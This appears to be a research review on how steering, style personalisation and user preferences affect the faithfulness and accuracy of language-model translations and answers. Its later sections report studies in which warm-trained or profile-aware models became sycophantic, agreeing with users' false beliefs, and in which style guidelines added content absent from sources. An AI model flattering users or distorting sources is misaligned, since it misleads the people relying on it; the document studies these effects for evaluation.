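*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) measured whether Llama 3.1 8B's answers stayed relevant when the model was steered toward a trait. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for topical relevance, deducting points for digressions and made-up material. Steered answers averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that received a prompt describing the trait instead. Coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

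These averages cover much more than style. They span 50 behaviours in five categories: formatting and style cues, personality traits, personas such as pirates and vegans, public figures such as Marie Curie, and harmful behaviours such as deception. One of the target behaviours was making things up, so successful steering would have lowered the relevance score in those trials. Developers can also steer in the opposite direction, for instance to restore factual accuracy.

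The averages also include steering strengths too high for any sensible use. Bas and Novak tested strengths from 1 to 20, all at layer 15. The wanted trait usually peaked at low to moderate strengths, while relevance and coherence fell steadily as strength increased, approaching zero at the highest values. An average of 44.0 could therefore combine fairly relevant answers at low strengths with nonsense at high ones, so it doesn't show that a carefully chosen style vector would halve relevance.

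Bas and Novak found that steering expressed personality traits slightly better than prompting the same model (90.8 against 87.9), but did much worse for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). They conclude that steering can change a disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as what Marie Curie discovered. Results for style cues varied widely. Steering could produce double spacing, but prompting often worked better for writing in capital letters.

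In a rewriting task, the model can take facts such as Marie Curie's biography from the source instead of recalling them, but it has to keep using the source. The drop in relevance suggests that strong steering can make this harder. Vectors built from more examples could help, because with them quality collapsed only at higher strengths, at least for the vegan persona.

### Predicting side effects before steering

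Steering a model toward brevity might also make it stop mentioning uncertainty. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such changes for 67 behaviours, including conciseness, empathy and disclosing uncertainty. They used Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

They first measured the side effects directly by steering about 50 behaviours in each model at several strengths. Another model rated the answers for all 67 behaviours, and they fitted a line to see how each rating changed with the strength. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and rated behaviours showed a reliable side effect. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and most ratings used a four-point scale. Random vectors changed ratings by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from what the vectors represented, not from the disturbance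 itself.

Most of the variation was in how elaborate or terse the answers were. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward minimal answers lowered the rating for giving examples by 0.92 points, so a preference for short answers can affect which material a reader gets. Steering the same model toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more. The fitted line covers strengths in both directions, so steering away from thoroughness should make the model disclose uncertainty less, as when "may reduce" becomes "cuts".

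The similarity between two steering vectors poorly predicts side effects, such as Gemma 3 4B becoming less thorough when steered toward disclosing uncertainty. Similarity is the same in both directions, but the side effects often differ. Among pairs with reliable effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

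Ong and colleagues instead made their forecasts from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers per model. From these they learned a map *W*, which estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear a few layers later. They also trained a probe *r*ⱼ for each behaviour *j*, a direction that indicates how strongly the behaviour is present in the activations. The predicted effect of steering behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* is

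*M*ᵢⱼ = (*Wv*ᵢ) · *r*ⱼ.

If the brevity vector, mapped through *W*, points away from the probe for disclosing uncertainty, their dot product is negative, and the forecast is that the model will disclose less uncertainty.

For the 10% of effects it ranked largest, the method predicted the direction correctly 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain similarity between vectors. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognize reliably. The method was worse at finding the largest effects than a guess based on which behaviours tend to react to any steering.

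The ratings behind these forecasts came from a language model, and when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing its scores, the two agreed closely on only four. The forecasts also describe an answer's general behaviour, so a model could disclose uncertainty somewhere in a summary and still delete an important "may". A developer could still use a forecast to decide what to test. If it predicts less disclosure of uncertainty, the test sources should contain plenty of hedges.

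## Do translations in a chosen translator's style stay faithful?

A model can learn a literary translator's habits from examples of their work. But those habits may include regular departures from the source, which a model that imitates the translator well would copy.

### Whose style should a translation have?

"Personalized translation" can mean preserving traits of the author, imitating the habits of a translator or user, or suiting the reader.

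Early work concentrated on the original author. Mirkin and colleagues found in 2015 that machine translation made it harder for a program to recognize an author's traits, according to the thesis *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020). In *Personalized Machine Translation* (2016), Rabinovich, Mirkin and colleagues then studied gender, which left a clear signal in original texts that both human and machine translation blurred. They treated men's and women's writing as two domains, as one might treat legal and medical texts, and adapted a translation system to each. They report that this kept more of the signal without harming quality. According to the thesis, the adapted systems did not improve on the baseline either, so quality probably stayed about the same.

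Keeping an author's gender recognizable can make a translation more or less faithful. A French translation in which a woman writes "je suis content" instead of "je suis contente" misrepresents who is speaking. But a system that translates her words into the phrases women use most often may make her sound more like a typical woman than she does in her own language.

*SAMAS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to preserve an author's rhythm in translation. The system converts a passage into a sequence of word lengths and measures how complex the pattern is. It uses the result to choose a series of prompts for translating the passage, one designed for dense prose like William Faulkner's or one for plain prose like Ernest Hemingway's. People preferred the system's style to that of five competitors, but they judged only style. The accuracy scores come from general translation benchmarks,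 so the study can't show whether the passages with the best style were also faithful.

Michel and Neubig (2018), in *Extreme Adaptation for Personalized Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a system to imitate each user's habits by adjusting how likely it was to choose each word. Scalena and colleagues count this among the few attempts to learn a style from unlabelled examples. Most developers had instead trained systems to control a fixed property such as formality. *Attribute-Controlled Translation with Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training for this kind of control improved both the match to a requested formality or gender and the quality of the translations across 71 language pairs. A translator's habits are harder to specify than formality, because nobody has a complete list of them.

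### Seven books with two translators each

In a paper published at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, Scalena and colleagues tested whether models could imitate a particular literary translator. They used seven books, each from a different language and with two professional English translations, including *Pinocchio*, *Crime and Punishment* and *Dream of the Red Chamber*. They tested three small models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

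For each book and model, the researchers trained a classifier to decide whether the first translator, the second translator or the model had written an English paragraph. It was right 86% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 77% for the Japanese book to 99% for the Chinese one. Two people who only had to distinguish human from machine translation in 100 paragraphs of *Pinocchio* were right about 60% of the time, so the classifier probably relies on patterns that readers overlook.

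Some differences are obvious, though. The first translator of *Dream of the Red Chamber* writes "thou wilt return to sleep perennial", while the second writes "your great dream shall end".

The classifier never sees the source. It can recognize a translator's manner in a paragraph that gets the plot wrong.

The researchers compared a plain request for a translation with several ways of imitating a translator. One put 20 of the translator's paragraphs in the prompt. Another had GPT-4o compare 20 such paragraphs with other translations and write style guidelines for the smaller model to follow. They also tried ordinary steering, ReFT (a small trained adjustment to the activations), and a new method based on a sparse autoencoder.

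### Steering only the features that identify a translator

The narrow features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the activations are mostly zero for any given text, so a developer can change a few of them instead of adding a whole style vector. The method has five steps:

1. Show the model source paragraphs with the chosen translator's versions, and the same paragraphs with contrasting versions. These come either from the model itself or from the other translator.
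2. Record the activations *z* at the last token of each of these prompts, and convert them into features with *h*(*z*) = ReLU((*z* − *b*)*W* + *c*). The autoencoder has already learned *W*, *b* and *c*, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. Find the features that best indicate which version a prompt contains, and keep 40 of them.
4. Calculate each selected feature's average for the chosen translator and for the contrasting versions.
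5. While the model translates, raise a feature linked to the chosen translator if it is below its average, and lower one linked to the contrasting versions if it is above its average. Then convert the features back into activations and multiply by the steering strength α.

The third step uses mutual information, which measures how much a feature *X* reveals about the version *Y*:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))].

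An on-or-off feature has mutual information of 1 bit, the maximum, if it is on in all 20 of the translator's versions and in none of the 20 others. If it is on in half of each group, it doesn't help tell the groups apart, and its mutual information is zero.

Both versions translate the same paragraph, so most of the story's content cancels out, but a translator's regular changes to the source can remain. For example, if a translator always softens insults, the method could raise features for milder words.

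### A closer match at the same COMET score

The table gives the results at a strength of 5 for the new method. "Style" is the average probability that the classifier assigns to the chosen translator.

| Method | Style, Gemma 2B | Style, Gemma 9B | Style, Llama 8B | COMET, Gemma 2B | COMET, Gemma 9B | COMET, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
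| Guidelines, contrast with the model | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Guidelines, contrast with the other translator | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 20 examples | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary steering | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ReFT | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Autoencoder, contrast with the model | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
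| Autoencoder, contrast with the other translator | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Every method made the translations more like the chosen translator's, and COMET scores hardly changed. The autoencoder gave the closest match for both Gemma models, but it was only slightly closer than putting 20 examples in the prompt. For Llama, ReFT and ordinary steering matched the translator better than the autoencoder did. A ready-made autoencoder existed for only one of Llama's layers, which may not have been the best one to steer.

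The imitation was weak. When the researchers steered Gemma 9B away from its own style, the classifier still attributed its translations to the model itself with an average probability of 54%. The results therefore don't show what would happen to the content if a model imitated a translator closely.

Steering and examples may work in similar ways inside the model. The researchers trained a probe to recognize, from the activations alone, when examples had given Gemma 2B a human translator's style. When they applied the probe to steered activations, it detected that style in 94% of the cases where steering had changed the classifier's label from machine to human, and in 7% of the cases where steering had failed. If the two methods work alike, they may also cause similar errors.

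Higher strengths ruined the translations. The study's text reports a major fall in COMET starting at a strength of 10, while one graph's caption puts the major drop at 50 and above. These can both be true if quality starts to fall seriously around 10 and collapses by 50. The printed examples fit this reading, since most of those at 50 are gibberish. The translation of one French sentence about bail was a string of words that repeated "goodness" and had a COMET score of 0.20, yet the classifier attributed it to the human translator. At very high strengths, the classifier labelled nearly all the output for some languages as human, so a good style score doesn't guarantee readable English.

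### Does a steady COMET score mean a faithful translation?

Scalena and colleagues conclude that personalization at moderate strengths preserved translation quality. Their evidence is the COMET score, with the chosen translator's own version as the reference. A translation can therefore score higher for resembling that version, and this gain can hide a loss from new errors.

One of their examples, from another passage of *Pinocchio*, shows how this could happen. In the Italian, someone closes the stable "meanwhile" ("intanto"), and Pinocchio, who has not eaten for hours, yawns so widely from hunger that his mouth looks like an oven. The translator Gemma 9B had to imitate wrote that the stable "was then shut".

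| Version | Change in content | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | None | 0.80 |
| Guidelines, contrast with the other translator | Adds "His tummy rumbled" | 0.80 |
| Autoencoder, contrast with the other translator | "then" instead of "meanwhile" | 0.84 |

The guidelines led the model to add a rumbling stomach that is not in Collodi's text, yet the score did not fall. The autoencoder version copied the translator's one-word departure from Collodi and scored highest. It also resembles the reference in other ways, so this word can't explain the whole difference in score.

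A passage from *Dream of the Red Chamber* shows that personalization can also correct errors. In it, a man looks at a picture of a bow with a citron hanging from it, beside a four-line verse. Gemma 2B produced these versions in the first translator's style:

| Version | Hanging from the bow | Blossom in the verse | Lines of the verse | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Plum blossom | Plum | Third line garbled | 0.49 |
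| 20 examples | Incense sticks | Plum | Last two missing | 0.65 |
| Autoencoder, contrast with the other translator | Citron | Pomegranate (correct) | All four present | 0.65 |

The classifier attributed both personalized versions to the chosen translator, and COMET gave them the same score, even though one leaves out half the verse. The steered version is clearly more faithful than the plain one, but it turns the picture of a bow into a real bow.

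The same verse shows another problem with the reference. In the Chinese text that the models received, a tiger meets a rhinoceros, but in both human translations it meets a hare, probably because the translators worked from a different edition of the novel. A model's output that correctly says "rhinoceros" therefore does not match the reference.

Averages can also hide rare but serious errors. Suppose a style request raises the scores of 98% of the 830 paragraphs in the seven test sets by 0.01, and lowers the scores of the other 2% by 0.30 because their translations lose an important fact. The average would still rise by about 0.004 (0.98 × 0.01 − 0.02 × 0.30).

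Some of GPT-4o's guidelines explicitly encouraged changes to the content. One for *Crime and Punishment* recommended adding undertones such as defiance or sarcasm "that may not be explicit in the original". If a character's plain answer becomes sarcastic, the reader gets a different idea of that character.

The experiment shows that moderate steering can bring a small model's translations closer to a chosen translator's without a general collapse in quality. COMET scores fell when the text became incoherent, so such a collapse would have lowered them. The experiment doesn't show whether the steered translations contain more wrong claims than the plain ones, since nobody checked them against the source. A simple first test would be to use the other translator's version as the reference, so that copying the chosen translator would not in itself raise the score.

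### Teaching a large model a company's style

A study at Amazon checked accuracy separately from style. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) trained the 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS to follow a company's style guide more closely when translating from English. They used human editors' corrections to an older system's translations. For Hindi, the guide prefers everyday borrowings to formal vocabulary, for example the English word "enter" in Hindi script instead of the Hindi "darj".

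Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 5,000 test segments in each language on seven criteria, including style, fluency and accuracy, which covered additions, omissions and mistranslations. Professional translators also judged 2,000 of the Hindi segments. The table shows the change in the percentage of segments that passed, compared with the same model before training.

| Test | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven criteria |
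|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, judged by Claude | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |
| Hindi, judged by translators | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 | +13.8 |
| Turkish, judged by Claude | +2.3 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |

Both Claude and the professional translators found that the Hindi translations followed the style guide much more often but were accurate slightly less often. The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to oversimplification. In the human ratings, most of the loss came from minor cases of untranslated text, while mistranslations and omissions hardly changed. The model may have carried the preference for English words too far.

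The Turkish results show no such loss, but the model's style also changed much less. The researchers filtered the Hindi corrections for style and punctuation but not the Turkish ones, so the stronger push toward a style in Hindi may explain the difference. They don't report the pass rates themselves, so readers can't tell whether the 5.4-point fall greatly increased a small number of errors or slightly increased a large one.

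The untrained model also had the style guide in its prompt, so the comparison shows the effect of training on a style, not the full effect of requesting one.

The loss of accuracy depended partly on the training method. An otherwise similar method without one of the constraints improved style less, by 15.4 points, and lowered accuracy more, by 6.4 points.

COMET was misleading here too, but in the opposite direction from the literary study. With the human corrections as references, COMET ranked the new system last of eight, even though that system passed all seven criteria most often. The editors had kept much of the older system's formal wording, so translations in the preferred everyday style looked less like the references.

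### Emotion in translations of *Oryx and Crake*

A translation can also change a novel's emotional tone when nobody asks for a style. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) compares Italian versions of 121 segments from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*: a published human translation, raw translations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model, and versions of those three edited by professional literary translators.

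They counted words from an Italian emotion lexicon, which gives each word a similarity to eight emotions, such as fear and joy. "Density" is the share of content words that appear in the lexicon. "Intensity" measures how strongly those words are associated with emotion. For a sentence with *m* matched words,

intensity = (1/8) Σₑ (1/*m*) Σ_w cos(*w*, *e*),

where *w* runs over the matched words and *e* over the eight emotions. A sentence with one very strong word can therefore have low density and high intensity.

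Each model's translation had a different profile, and editing usually moved it closer to the human translation. The differences in density were small. In the raw translations combined, 32.4% of the counted words were in the lexicon, compared with 32.6% after editing and 33.3% in the human translation. Editing sharply raised the intensity of GPT-4's translation but lowered the intensity of Mistral's.

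The versions differed most in the most emotional sentences. The researchers picked the 20 sentences with the highest emotional intensity in the human translation and counted how many stayed within one standard deviation of that intensity.

| Model | Raw translation | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 7 |
| Mistral | 6 | 4 |

The percentages printed beside these counts correspond to a total of 13 sentences instead of 20 (5 is given as 38%), so one of the two totals must be wrong. Either way, each change involves only one to three sentences. Castaldo and colleagues suggest that editors of the weak Mistral draft spent their effort on basic errors and had little left for emotion, which is plausible but untested.

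The comparison also probably makes the models look worse than they are. Some sentences would rank among the most intense because the human translator happened to choose a strong word, when another careful translator might well have chosen a milder one. More importantly, the researchers compared the Italian versions with one another, not with Atwood's English. If Atwood wrote that someone was afraid and the human translator wrote "terrified", a model that kept "afraid" would count as having lost emotion.

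A second experiment did compare translations with their sources. The language model TowerPlus 2B and NLLB, an older type of translation system, each translated a million-token sample of Italian science fiction from the website Wattpad into English. Both translations contained more emotional words than the source, and TowerPlus added more words of trust, surprise and anticipation than NLLB. The shifts were modest but statistically significant. Part of the increase may come from the lexicon used to count these words, which was built for English and later adapted to Italian, and so may cover more English words. That can't explain the differences between the two systems, since both translated the same stories into English.

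Editing a machine's draft can also weaken the editor's own voice, as it weakened Oeser's. In a study outside translation, *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited a model's drafts for writing tasks in which personal style mattered to them. The edited texts moved toward the participants' own style but stayed closer to the model's. Many participants still felt that the texts represented their style, so they might not notice that some of it was missing.

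### Telling the model who the reader is

A request about the reader, like a commission in skopos theory, describes the situation instead of giving the model a person's habits to copy. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, tested such requests by having models translate 504 English texts into each of five languages, with and without an instruction about audience, tone and purpose. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave each translation separate scores from 0 to 100 for preserving the meaning and suiting the instruction. The table shows the average change in each score when models received the instruction.

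| Model | Suits the instruction | Preserves the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +11.1 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +9.1 | +2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 | +3.6 |

The instructions helped most with informal texts. For the 27B model, they raised the score for how well translations fit the instruction by 16.5 points in conversations but only 2.5 in how-to texts, which already suit a model's default style.

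The smallest model sometimes failed completely. In Javanese, the share of outputs that were in the wrong language or not a translation at all rose from 7.0% to 45.5%. It often wrote Indonesian, or answered a question instead of translating it.

For the 12B model, an instruction worked much better than five example translations, which raised the score for suiting the instruction by only 2.9 points. In the literary study, examples usually worked better than written guidelines. One likely reason is that "a chat between friends" describes a situation well, while a translator's habits are hard to put into words. Merx and colleagues also picked their examples for similar content, not similar style.

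The apparent gain in meaning depends on what the judge knows. In the main test, the judge saw the instruction even when the translating model had not. When Merx and colleagues hid it from the judge and had the 27B model's translations rescored for meaning, the gains turned into losses:

| Language | Judge sees the instruction | Judge sees only the source |
|---|---|---|
| French | +2.4 | −2.3 |
| Khmer | +1.2 | −3.4 |

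A judge may excuse real errors if it knows the instruction, or penalize suitable changes if it doesn't. Merx and colleagues point out that no human rated the translations without seeing the instructions, so there is no human standard for deciding which judge is more accurate. The study therefore shows that larger models can adapt a translation to its readers, but not that they preserve more of the source when they do.

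One of their French examples contains both kinds of change. The English sentence is "I am glad that you agree", and the instruction describes a sarcastic message between two female friends. The model used the formal "vous" without the instruction, but with it wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement." The informal "tu" is right for friends, but "finalement" ("in the end") implies that the friend disagreed at first, which the English sentence doesn't state.

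In other cases the instruction made the translation more faithful. The plain Javanese version of a fairy tale's opening turned "a husband and wife" into a man and a woman, while the version with instructions kept them as a married couple. An instruction can also supply a fact that is missing from the sentence. In a separate test with eight languages, the clue to a person's gender was in the previous sentence. The 27B model used the correct gender in 47.0% of cases when given only the sentence, 67.5% when also given the context, and 72.9% with an explicit instruction. That test used fixed lists of correct and incorrect words, so the result doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

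## Do a user's preferences and preferred tone make answers less accurate?

Much of the research on whether tone and preferences make models less reliable concerns chatbots answering questions without a source text. It measures factual accuracy, not faithfulness, so it can show what kinds of errors a tone or preference can cause, but not how often a translation or summary departs from its source. That rate could be lower because the source supplies facts that a chatbot would have to recall, or higher because a source may contain hedges and opinions that a quiz question lacks.

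### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to write in a warmer style and tested whether they then made more mistakes. To create the training texts, they had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 answers from 1,617 conversations with people. They instructed GPT-4o to preserve "all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content without change", according to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

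The same instructions asked for reassurance and for validation of the user's feelings, so they covered more than style. The researchers also compared only 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals. If 2% of the rewrites had changed a fact, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that a random sample of 50 included none of them.

The five models were Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. Before the training, their error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Afterwards, they rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. For example, someone asked the warm Llama 70B whether vegetarian foods sold in shops commonly contain hidden meat. The answer began "I'm so glad you reached out" and said that many of them can contain it.

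The average rise, adjusted for model and task, was 7.4 points. The rise of 10 to 30 points in the study's abstract must describe particular models and conditions, since the average for plain questions is lower.

The researchers then added a sentence about the user to each question. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

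When users stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the original models, and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. The gap was already 6.8 points on questions with neither, so only about 4 of the 11 points come from a greater tendency to agree with the user, and the rest comes from the warm models' lower accuracy in general.

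### Was warmth the cause?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether further training can make a model less accurate whatever style it teaches. They trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations in a "cold" style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower.

Ibrahim and colleagues say they made the cold texts by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistakes that GPT-4o introduced in the warm rewrites would probably have stayed in the cold versions, so they can't easily explain why the warm models did worse. Warm answers were also shorter on average, but that doesn't explain the effect either, because adjusting for length only reduced it from 7.4 points to 7.0.

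Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that warm models should be compared with models trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with ChatGPT's original answers and once with warm rewrites. The table gives the models' average accuracy on three tests that Ibrahim and colleagues also used, covering trivia, common misconceptions and medicine.

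| Model | Before training | Trained on original answers | Trained on warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 63.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |

Training on the original answers lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 points, and training on warm answers lowered it by 5.9. The original answers serve as the control here, as a plain rewrite would, so warmth itself made almost no difference on average. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the training texts, which are long conversations, and the tests, which are mostly single questions. However, they report that warmth caused extra losses on some tasks.

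The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Shi and colleagues used only small models and about ten times as many conversations, so the training had more opportunity to harm the models. They also used multiple-choice questions for medicine and misconceptions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer freely, which makes it easier for a model to reassure the user instead of correcting them. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models were all larger and lost little or no accuracy. But the cold style was concise and direct, which may have helped with quiz questions and hidden some harm from the training. Both studies trained Llama 3.1 8B, but Ibrahim and colleagues made no cold version of it, so its results can't settle the matter.

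Ibrahim and colleagues also tested prompts that make a model warmer without any training, which avoids this problem. These prompts increased errors too, though less than training did and less consistently. For Qwen 32B, the increase reached 14 points when users stated a false belief.

When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a similar prompt, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43.4% to 21.7%, but its mathematics score rose from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the detailed prompt encouraged it to write out its reasoning. A request for warmth can therefore reduce accuracy without retraining, but the effect varies greatly by model and task.

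A user's tone can lower accuracy even if nobody has made the model warmer. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to questions, the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%. In some of these failures, the model referred the user to crisis support instead of answering.

### Concise answers seem less expert

Many users want short answers more than warm ones. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, tested how asking for one style affects others. They collected 12 common style words, such as "concise", "friendly" and "polite", from 127 papers on conversational agents. GPT-5-mini, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B then replied to the opening messages of 200 conversations, with and without an instruction such as "Please be concise in your response". Qwen3 8B judged whether the styled or the neutral reply seemed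 more expert, more helpful and so on.

The judge found the concise reply more expert in only 25.6% of comparisons and more helpful in 23.2%. If asking for concision had no side effects, the concise reply would seem more expert about half the time.

The judge rated how expert the answers sounded and did not check whether they were right. If someone asks at what temperature water boils at sea level, "100 °C" is as correct as a paragraph about air pressure, but the paragraph sounds more expert. The result still suggests that concise replies left out material that would have made them more convincing, though a user who asked for a short answer may not have wanted it.

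Asking for both qualities didn't solve the problem. When Llama 3 was asked to be concise and expert, its replies seemed more expert than neutral ones in 71% of comparisons, up from 28% when it was asked only to be concise. But they seemed more concise than neutral ones in only 48%, down from 81%, so asking for concision no longer had any visible effect.

Asking for a particular style may also affect a model's impartiality. When Qwen3 was asked to be engaging in everyday conversation, the judge rated its reply more impartial than the neutral one in only 30% of comparisons. This is also just one small model's judgment, but an engaging summary that takes sides would be unfaithful to a balanced source.

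### Preferences that break correct answers

Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, measured correctness directly. They took multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge, and added a relevant user preference, such as for concise answers or practical examples. The correct answer was the same with or without the preference.

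They call their main measure the breakage rate. Let *Q*\* be the set of questions that a model answers correctly when it has no preference to follow. Then

breakage rate = 1 − (questions in *Q*\* still answered correctly with the preference) / (all questions in *Q*\*).

The rate was about 5% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B, the best models on this measure, and 26% for Mistral 7B. Larger models in the same family were generally more robust.

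Breakage counts only the answers that a preference spoils, not those it corrects. Okite and colleagues also report "performance variation", which covers both. If *A* is the set of questions answered correctly without the preference and *B* the set answered correctly with it, then

performance variation = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

For GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B, the variation was above 8%. Suppose one of these models answers 100 questions correctly without a preference, but only 95 of those correctly with it. For the variation to exceed 8%, the preference must also have turned more than three wrong answers into right ones, since 1 − 95/103.3 is about 8%. The net loss is then fewer than two correct answers per 100. Models can also change their answers from one run to the next, so a second run without the preference would show how many right answers turn wrong by chance.

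A net loss of under two answers can still matter, because users see only the answer they receive. Someone whose correct answer became wrong isn't helped by another person's wrong answer becoming right.

The type of preference also mattered. On questions about common misconceptions, which tend to be short and simple, preferences for clarity and concision turned the fewest correct answers into wrong ones. Preferences for context or practical examples did so more often, and Okite and colleagues suspect that they made the models overthink. But on questions that need several steps of reasoning, a preference for concision could make a model skip a necessary step and get the answer wrong. So a concise answer can seem less expert to a judge and still be correct, if the model can reach it without writing out its reasoning.

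Adding irrelevant preferences, such as a taste in travel or entertainment, left the breakage rate about the same for most models. It mainly made them worse at following the relevant preference.

### Why two studies of sycophancy seem to disagree

Stored information about a user could make a model more likely to agree with their mistakes. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested this with nine models and 999 exam questions in philosophy and law. In each prompt, the user claimed to strongly believe a wrong answer. Half the prompts also included a short description of the user, based on randomly chosen traits such as age, education, income and personality.

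The false belief alone lowered accuracy in philosophy by an average of 14 points, compared with 15 points when the description was added. For eight of the nine models in philosophy and seven in law, the description did not significantly change how often the model agreed with the user. In law, Mistral Small agreed less often when it had the description (57.2%) than when it didn't (67.8%).

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found large increases in sycophancy among the 13 models they tested. They scored resistance to sycophancy from 0 to 100, with lower scores for answers that moved further toward the user's preferences. When the models received a user profile, GPT-5.4's score fell from 76.2 to 10.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 49.0 to 1.2. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell only to 64.6 with a profile, but to 20.3 when it also had memories of past conversations.

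The studies differed in their questions and in what they told the models about the user. Kelley and Riedl's exam questions had one right answer, which the model had to give as a single letter. The description of the user contained nothing about philosophy or law, so it gave the model no further reason to choose the wrong letter. Many of Wang and colleagues' questions had no single right answer, and the profile included the user's preference. When the researchers reversed that preference, 94.8% of the answers reversed too.

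Some of those reversals may be good advice. If someone who likes quiet places asks which of two towns to move to, the answer ought to change when the preference does. The same change would be a failure if the user had asked for a neutral comparison. The judge's score measures how far an answer moved toward the user, so it can't show whether the change was appropriate. Human annotators agreed with about 85% of a sample of the judge's sycophancy ratings, but this only confirms that the judge applied its definition sensibly.

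Each study also contains results that resemble the other's:

| Test | Information about the user | Effect of that information |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley and Riedl, exam questions | Random traits | No significant change in agreement for most models |
| Wang and colleagues, knowledge and mathematics questions | Profile unrelated to the answer | Accuracy fell by up to 4.3% |
| Kelley and Riedl, debates | Random traits | Replies to a user who disagreed were more open in 72.6% of comparisons |
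| Wang and colleagues, questions about preferences | Profile with the user's preference | Large fall in resistance to sycophancy for most models |

In both studies, the user's profile had little effect when a question had a fixed answer, but the model adapted to the user when it wrote freely about something open to debate.

In Kelley and Riedl's debates, a more "open" reply had more hedges, questions and acknowledgments of the other side. When a user disagreed with Qwen3 235B, adding a sentence or two about the user's age, gender, education, work and income made the model's replies more open in 83.5% of comparisons. The extra text itself was not the cause, because a description of Washington, D.C., of similar length had no effect on this model, the only one they tested this way. The model did not necessarily give up its position, but it expressed less certainty, which would count as a change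 of content in a rewritten text.

Personalization didn't always make models more agreeable. When users asked for personal advice, the personalized reply accepted their view of the problem more readily in only 26.8% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl suggest that a model acting as an adviser uses the user's traits to diagnose the problem differently, but in a debate it uses them to find common ground.

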